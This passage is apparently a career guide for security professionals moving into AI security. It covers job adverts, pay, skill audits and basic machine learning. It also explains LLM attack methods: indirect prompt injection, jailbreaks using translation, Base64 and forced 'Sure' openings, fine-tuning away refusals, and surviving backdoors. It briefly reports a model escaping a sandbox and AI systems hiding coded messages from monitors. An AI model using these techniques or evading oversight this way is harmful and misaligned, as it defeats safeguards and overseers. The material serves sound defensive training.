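| Citi, offensive security | Testing or red teaming, 5+ years | Not listed | Working knowledge of LLMs | Not listed |

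| Job | Degree | Certificates | Clearance or citizenship | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safeguards red team | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not listed | Not listed | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not listed | Not listed | $320,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic, software security | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not listed | Not listed | $320,000–405,000 |
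| OpenAI, agent products | Not listed | Not listed | Background check | $347,000–490,000 plus equity |
| Google DeepMind, agentic red team | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not listed | Not listed | $174,000–253,000 plus bonus and equity |
| Microsoft AI, Copilot security | Degree or equivalent experience | Not listed | Not listed | $139,900–274,800; up to $304,200 in San Francisco and New York |
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | Not listed | Not listed | Basic vetting; eligibility for more preferred | £65,000–145,000 |
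| CAISI, agent security | Can't replace experience | Can help show basic IT experience | US citizenship | $121,785–197,200 |
| Citi, offensive security | Bachelor's or equivalent; master's preferred | Not listed | Not listed | $87,280–212,160 |

Employers most often ask for practical security experience, and those that specify a number of years usually want at least five. Most also want people who can explain a finding to an engineer or an executive, and several want testers who can turn an attack they found by hand into an automated test.

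Requirements for AI knowledge vary much more, and depend more on the job than on the employer. The requirements in Anthropic's adverts range from no machine learning to research experience with LLM agents. The red-team jobs usually require experience attacking products built on models. Few employers want someone who has trained a model, and those that do are mostly hiring researchers.

None of the sixteen adverts requires a security certificate. CAISI comes closest, accepting certification as one way to show basic IT experience. Employers may treat certificates differently for governance jobs, which the sample doesn't cover, and recruiters may still notice one on a CV. A doctorate is also rarely necessary. Only Microsoft's Copilot advert mentions one, where it reduces the years of experience required.

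Anthropic and OpenAI pay far more than the other employers. The bottom of Anthropic's range for the Safeguards job is above the top of the range for the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Citi jobs in the table. Bonuses and equity can add a great deal, but the adverts don't give their value, so the gap in total pay could be smaller or larger. Location also matters, since Citi's figures are for Tampa and Anthropic's Safeguards job is based in San Francisco, with remote work possible.

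British pay is harder to compare. Citi gave no salary range when it advertised the offensive security job in London and Belfast. The AI Security Institute splits its salaries into a base and a technical allowance, and adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base alone. The middle of its five levels pays £105,000 to £115,000, of which £61,620 is the base, so the pension contribution adds about £17,850 a year.

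### Which requirements are real

Government requirements are the easiest to interpret because officials check them formally. CAISI advertised a senior post assessing the hacking abilities of AI models. Applicants needed a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret intelligence, so even an excellent exploit developer without one would have been ineligible. The post also required a degree in computer science, or another degree with 30 semester hours in mathematics, statistics and computing.

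Employers are more flexible than their lists of requirements suggest, though it's hard to know by how much. All six Anthropic adverts include the same paragraph encouraging people to apply even if they don't meet every minimum or preferred qualification. The AI Security Institute describes its list as examples of useful expertise and doesn't expect one person to have all of it.

Some employers list more preferred qualifications than almost any applicant has. For the hardware job, Anthropic would like at least eight years in systems security, experience of physical attacks on chips, a background in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended), and five or more talks as first author at top security conferences. An applicant who meets the minimum requirements and has one or two of these extras is probably a serious candidate.

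Other preferred qualifications are close to essential. Google DeepMind lists coding as preferred, but the duties include writing code that turns each newly discovered weakness into an automated test, so someone who can't program couldn't do the job. It's sensible to read the duties first and treat any skill they depend on as required, even if it is listed as preferred.

The exact wording of a job ad can also matter. Citi asks for depth in "at least one" field, so a detection engineer doesn't need the kernel-code experience the ad also describes. In the description of its reinforcement-learning job, Anthropic asks for "interest or experience" in training safe models, but in the list of requirements it asks for experience with machine learning. An applicant with strong security research and a small machine-learning project could reasonably apply. Close reading has limits, though, because Anthropic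 uses its model Claude to help create job descriptions.

Suppose a penetration tester has six years of experience with web applications, good Python, two CVEs and no experience with AI. She meets most of the minimum requirements for Anthropic's Safeguards job but lacks experience with jailbreaking and LLM test automation. She is a year short of the experience OpenAI asks for, and OpenAI also wants experience of attacking AI systems. She has enough experience for the lowest grade at Citi and could acquire the AI literacy in her own time. Microsoft's Copilot job suits her less than its short list of requirements suggests, because Microsoft wants someone who has designed or built defences. Her main gap for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Citi jobs is that she has never tested a product built on an LLM.

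Entry requirements are occasionally lower. *Cybersecurity Engineer*, an advert on the technology jobs site Built In, describes one suitable candidate as a penetration tester with at least a year's experience who has designed CTF challenges, writes strong Python and is interested in AI safety.

### The application

Anthropic requires a CV or a LinkedIn profile from applicants to its Frontier Red Team, while a cover letter is optional. It also asks why they want to work there, and says that it values this answer highly and that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. Applicants who put all their effort into the CV may be neglecting this answer, which is the part of the application that a security specialist with no record in AI can most easily improve.

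CAISI had stricter rules. Its staff read only the first two pages of a résumé, and applicants got no credit for a job unless they gave its dates and the hours they worked. These rules matter more than they would at a company, because CAISI didn't score or rank applicants. Everyone who met the minimum requirements went forward to the selecting official, and a person with the right experience could miss that minimum by leaving out the relevant detail.

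Citi uses software to compare applicants' skills with the job, although the bank says people make all the decisions. It is therefore sensible for applicants to use the advert's terms, such as "prompt injection" or "vulnerability assessments", for work they have really done.

### Work tests and interviews

The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* gives the clearest account of how an employer selects staff. Applicants for the institute's technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with its leaders.

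For the misuse red team, candidates can expect some or all of these stages:

1. an initial assessment
2. a screening call
3. a research interview
4. a technical assessment
5. a behavioural interview
6. a final interview with senior leaders

Some interviewers are not technical staff, so candidates who cannot explain a jailbreak in plain language are likely to struggle.

Anthropic also uses take-home assessments and live interviews, but its adverts don't describe their order or content. The adverts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Citi don't describe the selection stages, so applicants there may need to ask the recruiter what to prepare.

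None of the sixteen adverts mentions references. If a candidate's best work is confidential, a former manager who can vouch for it could still help, particularly with an employer that wants to see public work.

### Using AI in an application

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) sets different rules on AI use for each stage of hiring. Applicants should write the first draft of their CV and answers themselves. They may use Claude to improve that draft and to prepare for interviews. They complete take-home assessments and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic says otherwise. These rules replaced an earlier ban on AI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic planned to keep revising them.

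The AI Security Institute lets applicants use AI to support an application as long as every example is true and comes from their own experience. It may withdraw an application that presents AI-generated ideas as the applicant's own. CAISI had the strictest rule. It invited applicants to answer four optional, unscored narrative questions and required them to certify that they had used their own words, without help from a consultant or an AI model.

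Someone who sends the same text to several employers could easily break one employer's rules on AI help. Anthropic accepts answers that Claude has polished, but an applicant who submitted one to CAISI would have signed a false statement. The safest approach is to keep a draft of everything written without AI.

### Visas and clearances

Anthropic sponsors visas, though it can't do so for every role or candidate. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and also sponsors visas. CAISSI employs only US citizens. The site that reposted JPMorgan Chase's AI red-team job listed it as offering no visa sponsorship, but applicants may want to confirm this with the bank.

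Clearances can take longer to arrange than a visa, and residence requirements are often the obstacle. Recruits to the institute's misuse red team need a criminal record check and a basic personnel check, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Applicants for the security engineering job don't need to hold the higher security clearance (SC) already, because the institute will sponsor it.

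The AI Security Institute's pages differ on how long applicants must have lived in the UK. Its careers page lists two or more years as the usual requirement for SC, while its security engineering advert lists five. Applicants with between two and five years may want to ask before applying. Developed vetting, which is more thorough, usually requires at least ten years. Strict vetting requirements don't always come with high pay. The Alan Turing Institute required eligibility for developed vetting for a two-year post paying £45,505 to £51,465.

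People who already have a clearance, often from military or intelligence work, have an advantage in these jobs. The CAISI post that required a TS/SCI clearance was closed to anyone who would have had to start the clearance process.

### What employers say they can't find

Both notices from CAISI state that its parent agency faces "a severe shortage of candidates". This is standard wording that justifies a faster hiring procedure, and it refers to whole occupations in government computing, so it doesn't show a shortage of AI red teamers in particular. It also didn't guarantee any vacancies, and hiring stopped later in the year.

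Recruiters' statements are more specific, but recruiters have their own interests. Coker (2026) interviewed several for *Hiring for the AI Era*. Ajay Hayre, who recruits security staff for the British firm Robert Walters, said AI had shifted demand towards people with expertise in it and that some businesses were hiring for new AI roles. Jon Brandt of ISACA, a professional association that sells certificates, said companies with advanced AI projects needed extra staff, partly to fill gaps in documentation and data governance. His comment is one of the few signs of demand for people from governance and compliance.

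Jeff Combs, a careers consultant, said a "staggering" number of security professionals had lost their jobs over three years because of AI. Many told him that their employers were cutting payroll to pay for AI. Combs probably meets more people who have lost their jobs than people who are content in theirs, so his impression may exaggerate the problem. But it doesn't contradict Hayre's, because a company can dismiss analysts who sort alerts while failing to find someone who can secure its AI agents.

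Employers seem to be shortest of experienced people, as the SANS survey found, while beginners face a shortage of jobs. Coker cites a July 2026 survey by ISC2, a certification body, in which 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity for the NFL, the American football league, told Coker that AI risked displacing these entry-level jobs. If it does, companies will have fewer experienced people to recruit later.

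Citi's adverts describe a more specific need for people who can take a flaw that AI has found and give the application team a working fix. This matches the shift from finding flaws to dealing with them that Cisco's consortium expects. A penetration tester who has spent years arguing with developers about which bugs to fix first has more relevant experience than the job title might suggest.

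## Which security skills carry over and which do not

Someone who has picked a target job can audit their skills by comparing its duties with work they have already done. It helps to list past work as tasks, such as "tested the login system of a payments app", rather than subjects, such as "web security". For each duty, they can ask whether they could already do it on an AI product, would have to change their method, or have never done anything like it.

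Many security tasks won't change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted a guide to applying its general security framework to AI and took comments on it until January 2026, the National Law Review reported. Farmer and Abutouq, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser, note that the draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever AI needs no special treatment. The National Academies, in a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, likewise ranked ordinary break-ins first among the risks, because an intruder who reaches the data, model or software can alter or disable it. That ranking suits a self-contained system better than an agent that reads strangers' emails, because a stranger may only need to send an email to attack the agent.

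### Where conventional habits fail

A penetration tester usually runs an exploit, sees it work and writes it up. But a language model can give different answers to the same message, so one failed attempt proves little. OffSec's guide *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) calls this the biggest mental shift for testers. OffSec sells courses in both penetration testing and AI red teaming.

Suppose an injected message gets the furniture retailer's agent to refund the wrong order in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the flaw. If the attempts are independent, she needs 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. She reports her finding as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves a goal defined in advance. The rate means little unless she also gives the number of attempts.

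Retesting after a fix is just as awkward. If an attack works 3% of the time, a test of 100 attempts will miss it about one time in twenty. So 100 failed attempts can't rule out a 3% success rate, and an attacker can send the same message many more times than that.

Some security flaws have no complete fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary software flaws, which developers can often fix with a small code change, with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in image recognition for more than a decade and made little progress against them. Conventional security has a few similar problems. Spectre, a family of processor flaws, has no general fix, so the industry blocks known attacks and makes new ones harder to carry out.

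Sinha and colleagues recommend handling models the same way, by layering protections and reporting a class of weakness separately from its instances. If the retailer blocks one injected sentence, it has dealt with only one instance. A cap on refunds limits the loss when a differently worded sentence gets through.

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an order number. Developers can prevent the attack by sending their own command and the customer's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. With a language model, developers can label the parts of the sequence and train the model to prioritize the operator's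 instructions, which makes attacks fail more often but doesn't guarantee that they will.

In what Cisco calls indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in a retrieved document, so checking a customer's message isn't enough. An engineer used to looking for a missing input filter should also ask what the agent could do if it obeyed the attacker.

Harm can also occur without a breach. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of Samsung engineers who pasted the company's source code into ChatGPT for help with debugging. A chatbot that encourages a distressed customer to hurt himself may be working as its engineers configured it, with no data stolen and no server down.

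Security staff may not be the right people to judge such cases. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists about psychological harm and chemists or virologists about weapons. They also advise looking after testers who have to read disturbing output. NVIDIA's AI red team considers product abuse and technical flaws in the same framework.

### Six starting points

| Starting point | Carries over unchanged | Needs adapting | New | Nearest AI security role |
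|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Agreeing scope, web and API testing, writing reports | Reconnaissance, injection attacks, test automation | Jailbreaks, poisoned documents, attacks that spread between agents | AI red teamer |
| Application security engineer | Code review, access control, checking software libraries | Threat models, input handling, tests before release | Limits on an agent's tools, defences that assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker | AI or ML security engineer |
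| Cloud or infrastructure engineer | Identity, network boundaries, secrets, logging | Isolating and monitoring clusters of AI chips | Guarding weights, treating the model as a possible intruder | Lab infrastructure security engineer |
| SOC analyst or incident responder | Triage, timelines, preserving evidence | Detection rules, containment, recovery | Records of prompts and tool use, tracing poisoned data | AI or ML security engineer working on detection |
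| GRC specialist | Policies, audit evidence, supplier reviews | Risk assessment, choice of controls | Reading model test results, bias, the AI life cycle | AI governance and risk lead |
| Hardware or cryptography specialist | Firmware analysis, key management, tamper detection | Proving what a chip is and where it is | Checking what a training run did | Verification specialist |

For penetration testers, OffSec describes reconnaissance as the same discipline with new targets, such as models, data sources and the connections between agents. It still needs some adapting, because a model asked to list its tools may list one that doesn't exist, so the tester has to check. Moving through a network has a closer parallel, since a tester who controls one agent may be able to make it send instructions to another, much as she would use one compromised account to reach the next.

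OffSec says moving into AI security takes 50 to 100 hours of study, or 6 to 12 weeks for most people with a job. That estimate covers preparation for its own exam, and OffSec offers no data on how long people take to become employable.

Application security engineers probably have the shortest move of the six. Sinha and colleagues expect flaws in complex AI products to come more often from the model's connections to other software than from the model alone. Combining parts that are each safe can make a product unsafe. The retailer's refund tool, for example, may have been safe when only trained clerks could use it, but become unsafe once an agent could use it after reading a customer's email. An engineer who already reviews which programs may call which functions will recognise the problem, and mainly has to learn how easily outsiders can influence the agent.

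Cloud and infrastructure engineers know how to keep outsiders away from valuable files, and that skill carries over to protecting model weights. They are less used to defending against the software they host. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues thought misaligned systems posed very little risk, or misbehaved only in artificial tests. 80,000 Hours has since reported that Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated "sandbox computer" during its training. The charity also warns that AI systems may hide coded messages in harmless-looking text, which a monitor that checks only the plain meaning would miss.

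An incident responder's usual first moves can fail when an AI model is attacked. After an ordinary intrusion, she might wipe the affected machine and restore a clean backup. But the Coalition for Secure AI warns that poisoned training data can corrupt a model's behaviour months later, when the backups may also be poisoned. She would need to know which data went into each version of the model, and many companies may not have kept that record. A teaching outline from Harper College (2024), an American community college, places AI forensics alongside incident response, so at least some teachers expect the two to develop together.

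GRC specialists can keep much of their method. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, based its *SAFE-AI Full Report* on NIST's existing standards for choosing and assessing security controls, and added threats from its own catalogue of attacks on AI. The old questionnaires need more work. The retailer's refund agent could pass every question about passwords, encryption and software updates without the assessor ever asking what happens when a customer's email contains instructions for the agent.

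Hardware and cryptography specialists may find their knowledge in greater demand in AI security than in the general cybersecurity market. Ullah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?*, examined 12,161 job adverts from 2022, and cryptography was not among the 20 important technical skills they listed. But it is central to verifying how AI systems are trained. 80,000 Hours wants specialists who can check the properties of a training run well enough to stop a national government from cheating. This work requires some knowledge of how training uses chips, because specialists can't detect cheating without knowing what an honest run looks like.

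### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming should be a branch of cyber red teaming rather than a separate profession. Attackers take the easiest route into a product, whether through the model or a stolen password, so a team that tests only one of these routes isn't imitating a real attacker. They make this case in a position paper and don't test whether combined teams find more flaws.

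Their main evidence comes from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. They compared the stages of an engagement that each group of papers described. All of the AI papers reported attacking an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for targets, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none reported attacking an AI component.

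The split between the cyber and AI papers is suspiciously clean, and may partly result from how the papers were sorted. A paper about a cyber team that attacks a model could easily have been classified as AI. Published research also differs from paid work, since an academic who attacks a model on her own computer has no client to agree terms with. Microsoft's AI red team had already combined reconnaissance, prompt injection and data theft in a single operation, so the division is less strict in practice than in the literature.

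Sinha and colleagues say AI red teams rarely start from a realistic attacker, and cite criticism of jailbreak researchers for ignoring easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search. They also find that AI red teaming lacks agreed rules for testing and disclosure. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Many open-source tools for AI red teaming are research code that nobody regularly maintains. A penetration tester who can define a plausible attacker, negotiate rules of engagement and keep a test suite working can therefore help an AI team from the start.

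Those who disagree believe that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. They have proposed new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) with their own rules. They also fear that treating AI red teaming as cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it while the technology is changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues reply that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other systems, even if the systems themselves differ in kind, because an attacker has no reason to care which part is AI. They add that someone has to test how the parts interact, and that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

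The reply is convincing about who should test an AI product, but less so about how to handle the findings. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many model flaws have no known fix, that some harms need outside experts to assess, and that disclosure may need longer deadlines and more parties. These substantial differences from conventional vulnerabilities support much of the case for separate AI disclosure centres. Someone planning a career doesn't have to settle that question. Anyone who tests a whole AI product needs both conventional and AI security skills, and a conventional tester is most likely to lack experience of attacking the AI component.

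### Is it harder to learn AI or security?

80,000 Hours claims that security people can learn the relevant AI more easily than AI people can learn security, for three reasons:

- The AI knowledge these jobs need is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves.
- Thinking like an attacker takes time and practice, and the problems are too urgent to wait while AI specialists learn it.
- Most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, so a newcomer who has it can save colleagues from reinventing existing methods.

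The point about leaders explains why security people are useful, but it isn't evidence that either subject is harder. The argument from mindset is stronger, though AI research has its own habits that take practice, such as judging when an experimental result is a fluke. If security people could easily learn machine learning in depth, the charity presumably wouldn't find people with both kinds of expertise so scarce.

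There is little historical support for the claim. AI Village recalled that in the field's early years, more people moved from machine learning into security than the other way. OffSec also says that most people hired into AI security so far came from machine learning or data science, although it gives no figures. This may only reflect incentives, because few security employers gave their staff any reason to study models before ChatGPT.

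The 2026 job adverts support 80,000 Hours' view when the work is on the systems around the model. Anthropic's infrastructure jobs, Microsoft's Copilot security job and Citi's testing jobs require little or no AI experience. The adverts are less encouraging when the work is on the model itself, because the labs' red teams want people who have already attacked AI. Google DeepMind accepts a background in adversarial machine learning instead of one in security, which suggests that it thinks some AI specialists can learn security.

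The claim therefore holds for lab infrastructure and hardware, and for much of the engineering that protects AI products. It probably holds for governance too, but none of the adverts was for a governance job. It is only partly true for red teaming at a lab, because a penetration tester may have less to learn than a machine-learning engineer but has to learn it before applying. It fails for research posts such as those on the AI Security Institute's misuse red team, which wants published machine-learning papers that a few months of self-study won't produce.

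### A checklist from the US government

NIST's NICE framework catalogues the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity work. In March 2024, NIST introduced a competency area called AI Security, which then had only a title and a description. In June 2025, NIST sought comment on a draft list of the area's contents in *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment*. The list in *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, released that December, has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements.

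NIST newly drafted 38 of these 90 statements. The other 52, or 58%, were already part of the framework. That share is only a rough measure of how much conventional security knowledge still applies, because a statement that takes an afternoon to learn counts as much as one that takes a year.

The list now covers more than its title suggests. The older description, reproduced by the US cyber defence agency CISA, covered securing AI against attack, containing it and countering its malicious use. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, so some items concern the everyday use of AI tools. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* calls the contents a "broad, basic set" and says that AI duties for particular jobs may follow. Someone who meets every item has a good general grounding but may still not qualify for a specific job.

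*Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a blog post by the security company Network Intelligence, quotes eight AI-specific statements from the June draft. The table gives an example of a practical test for each, based on the furniture retailer's agent.

| Subject of the draft statement | A practical test |
|---|---|
| AI model vulnerabilities | Explain how someone could imitate a model by sending it thousands of questions, and how this differs from stealing its weights |
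| Data poisoning | List every source the model learns from and who can change each one |
| The AI system life cycle | Name a security check for each step from collecting data to retiring the model |
| Measuring risk that nobody can explain | Estimate how often an attack works, with a margin of error, without knowing why it works |
| Types of AI bias | Say what data would reveal that the agent refuses refunds to one group of customers more often |
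| Misinformation and disinformation | Trace how a false statement in a manual would reach a customer |
| Writing prompts | Test one weakness with ten differently worded messages |
| Spotting mistakes and hallucinations | Check an answer against the returns policy and mark each claim the policy doesn't support |

NIST may have reworded these statements after the consultation, so a full audit should use the spreadsheet it publishes. NIST's *Change Logs* list a newer version, 2.2.0 from April 2026, which updates the areas on cryptography and on building security into software development. Those two areas are useful additional checklists for cryptographers and application security engineers.

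### Two worked audits

Scoring makes it easier to decide which gap to close first. In these two invented examples, a requirement has an importance of 3 if it is essential for the job, 2 if some of the duties depend on it and 1 if it is an extra. Skill levels run from 0 to 3:

- 0: has never done it
- 1: has studied it or tried it in an exercise
- 2: has done it on a realistic system
- 3: has done it repeatedly at work

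The gap is the importance multiplied by the number of levels the person is short.

Ruth, the penetration tester with six years' experience and two CVEs, wants to work as an AI red teamer at a frontier lab, in a job with requirements similar to those of Anthropic's Safeguards team. Her main gap for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Citi jobs was that she had never tested a product built on an LLM.

| Requirement | Importance | Level needed | Ruth's level | Gap |
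|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web and application testing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clear reports | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Published findings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Attacking models and agents | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Measuring attack success rates | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Automating LLM tests | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fraud and abuse scenarios | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Her gaps, in order, are:

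1. Attacking models and agents. She has never jailbroken a model or planted an injection.
2. Measuring success rates. She is used to reporting that an exploit works, and now has to report how often.
3. Automating LLM tests. Her scripts look for a fixed response, but a model can comply with an attack in many different words.
4. Fraud and abuse. She has tested payment pages for technical flaws, but has rarely asked how a customer might cheat using only the features on offer.
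5. Adversarial machine learning. She mainly needs the vocabulary, which she can get from the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025).

Ruth can work on the top three skills on her list together by attacking a practice agent many times and recording the results. The mathematics of adversarial examples comes last on the list, so she shouldn't spend her first month on it.

Colin has worked in GRC at a bank for four years. He assesses suppliers, prepares evidence for auditors and uses a chatbot most days. He wants to become an AI governance and risk lead. Some of the requirements for that job come from DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, a US Defense Department list of the knowledge and skills for a similar role. The list marks knowledge of AI security risks as core, so that knowledge has an importance of 3 here. The other importance scores are a matter of judgement, and the list is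 heavier on ethics than a bank's might be.

| Requirement | Importance | Level needed | Colin's level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and assessing controls | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Policies and audit evidence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Privacy of personal data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Leading assessments across departments | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Interpreting tests of a model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AI security risks and remedies | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
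| The AI life cycle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bias and its remedies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

His gaps, in order, are:

1. Leading assessments. He has contributed to many but has only once shadowed the person in charge.
2. Interpreting tests of a model. If a supplier told him its product was 98% accurate, he wouldn't know to ask which cases made up the other 2%.
3. AI security risks. He has read about prompt injection but couldn't yet say which controls would limit the damage.
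4. The AI life cycle. He knows when the bank reviews a supplier, but not when a supplier's retrained model should trigger a new review.
5. Bias. It ties with the life cycle on score, but he should learn the life cycle first because bias can enter at several of its stages.

Colin's largest gap isn't related to AI, so a machine learning course wouldn't close it. He would do better to apply for jobs as an AI governance analyst, or to ask the bank to let him lead the assessment of one small AI project.

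## Learning the machine learning the work requires

Ruth, the penetration tester, needs to understand why an attack on a model works only some of the time, and Colin, the GRC specialist, needs to know what to ask when a supplier claims 98% accuracy. Neither will design a model. 80,000 Hours calls a basic understanding of AI systems helpful but "emphatically not required", though the labs ask for more in their red-team adverts.

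A sensible order is to learn how training works, then how an LLM writes text, how fine-tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests, how it connects to documents and tools, and finally how people attack it. Each step needs a test that a learner could fail, because people can easily watch hours of lectures and retain very little.

### Step 1: training a model

A model is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose the furniture retailer wants to predict how many days a delivery will take. Its model multiplies the distance, in hundreds of miles, by a single weight, which starts at 2. For a 200-mile delivery, the model predicts 4 days, but the delivery takes 6.

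Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, which researchers call the loss. If we use the squared error, the loss here is (4 − 6)² = 4. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the loss, so the training program raises the weight by a small fraction of the gradient's size. With a fraction of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 2.4, the prediction rises to 4.8 days and the loss falls to 1.44. The program repeats this with other deliveries until the loss stops falling.

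Training an LLM follows much the same procedure, except that it has billions of weights, and backpropagation calculates the gradient for all of them in one pass backwards through the model. Nobody writes a rule for 200-mile deliveries, so there is no line of code to correct when the delivery model gets one wrong. Anyone who can add false delivery records to the training data can shift the weight, which is how data poisoning works.

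A model with many weights may memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them can be misleading. Engineers therefore hold some examples back from training and test the model on those.

Even then, a single accuracy figure can be misleading, and this is the part of the step Colin needs. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 refund requests are fraudulent, and a supplier's filter correctly classifies 98% of the fraudulent requests and 98% of the honest ones. It catches 98 frauds but wrongly flags 198 honest customers, so about two out of three flags are false alarms. A filter that never flagged anybody would catch no fraud, yet it would be 99% accurate, compared with 98% for the supplier's filter.

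A programmer can test their understanding by training a small classifier to separate phishing emails from ordinary ones. After each round, they plot the loss on the training emails and on emails held back from training, then explain why the two lines move apart. Someone who doesn't program can ask a supplier for its product's rates of missed attacks and false alarms, then work out what those rates would mean for their own company.

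### Step 2: producing text

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of those results.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent to refund somebody else's order, and only three tokens have a realistic chance of starting the reply.

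| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| "Which" | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| "Done" | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. If "Done" leads to a refund, a tester who sends the request once has a 91% chance of seeing a harmless answer, so one failure proves little. If the attack succeeds on her first try, she still can't tell whether it works 9% of the time or every time.

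An attacker tries to change the scores. If a more persuasive message raises the score of "Done" from 0 to 2, the probability of "Done" rises from 9% to 42%. Either message could get a refund, so a tester has to compare their success rates to see that the second is a much better attack.

The retailer can also change the odds with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the original scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Done" falls to 1.6%. So a tester has to use the same settings as the real product. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), suggests stopping users from changing the temperature or seeing the probabilities as one defence.

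In a real product, the decision to issue a refund usually depends on many tokens, so testers repeat the attack to measure its success rate instead of calculating the rate from the scores.

A learner who understands this step can calculate the probabilities for a new set of scores by hand. They can then write a short program that draws 100 tokens, and predict the result before running it. With the scores in the table, "Done" should appear about 9 times, but any count from 4 to 15 would be normal.

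### Step 3: fine-tuning and refusals

Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives the real next token a low probability. After pre-training alone, the model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning continues an LLM's training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as customers' questions paired with good answers. Developers may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its ratings to reward the LLM for better answers.

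Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals or by giving it examples of such requests followed by refusals. This makes a refusal more likely when a new request resembles those examples, but the model may still contain the information it withholds.

Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. The first is to write a request that the model can understand but that looks unlike anything in its refusal training. An attacker might translate the request into a less common language, encode it in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters), or replace "steal" with "pilfer". The second is to make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse, for example by telling it to begin its answer with "Sure". Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts by agreeing is more likely to continue that way.

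According to one theoretical result, if a model has any chance at all of some unwanted behaviour, there is a prompt that will trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore can't rule it out. But the result doesn't show how hard such a prompt is to find, and making attackers work harder is still worthwhile.

A thief who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, without needing a clever prompt. Customers may be able to do the same if the developer offers fine-tuning through an online service.

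Further training also may not remove a backdoor from a model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have found some backdoors that survived a customer's fine-tuning and others that survived additional safety training. If the retailer downloads a poisoned model and trains it on its own support conversations, the hidden trigger may still be there.

As a practical test, a learner can fine-tune a small open model to refuse questions about a harmless topic, such as sofas. They then count how many of 50 new questions about sofas it refuses, and look for a rewording that gets an answer. They should also ask about tables and beds, to check that the training hasn't made the model refuse questions about other furniture.

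### Step 4: retrieval, tools and agents

An LLM's weights contain nothing about an order a customer placed this morning, so the software has to look it up. To search manuals and policies, the software usually splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software converts the customer's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and pastes them into the prompt.

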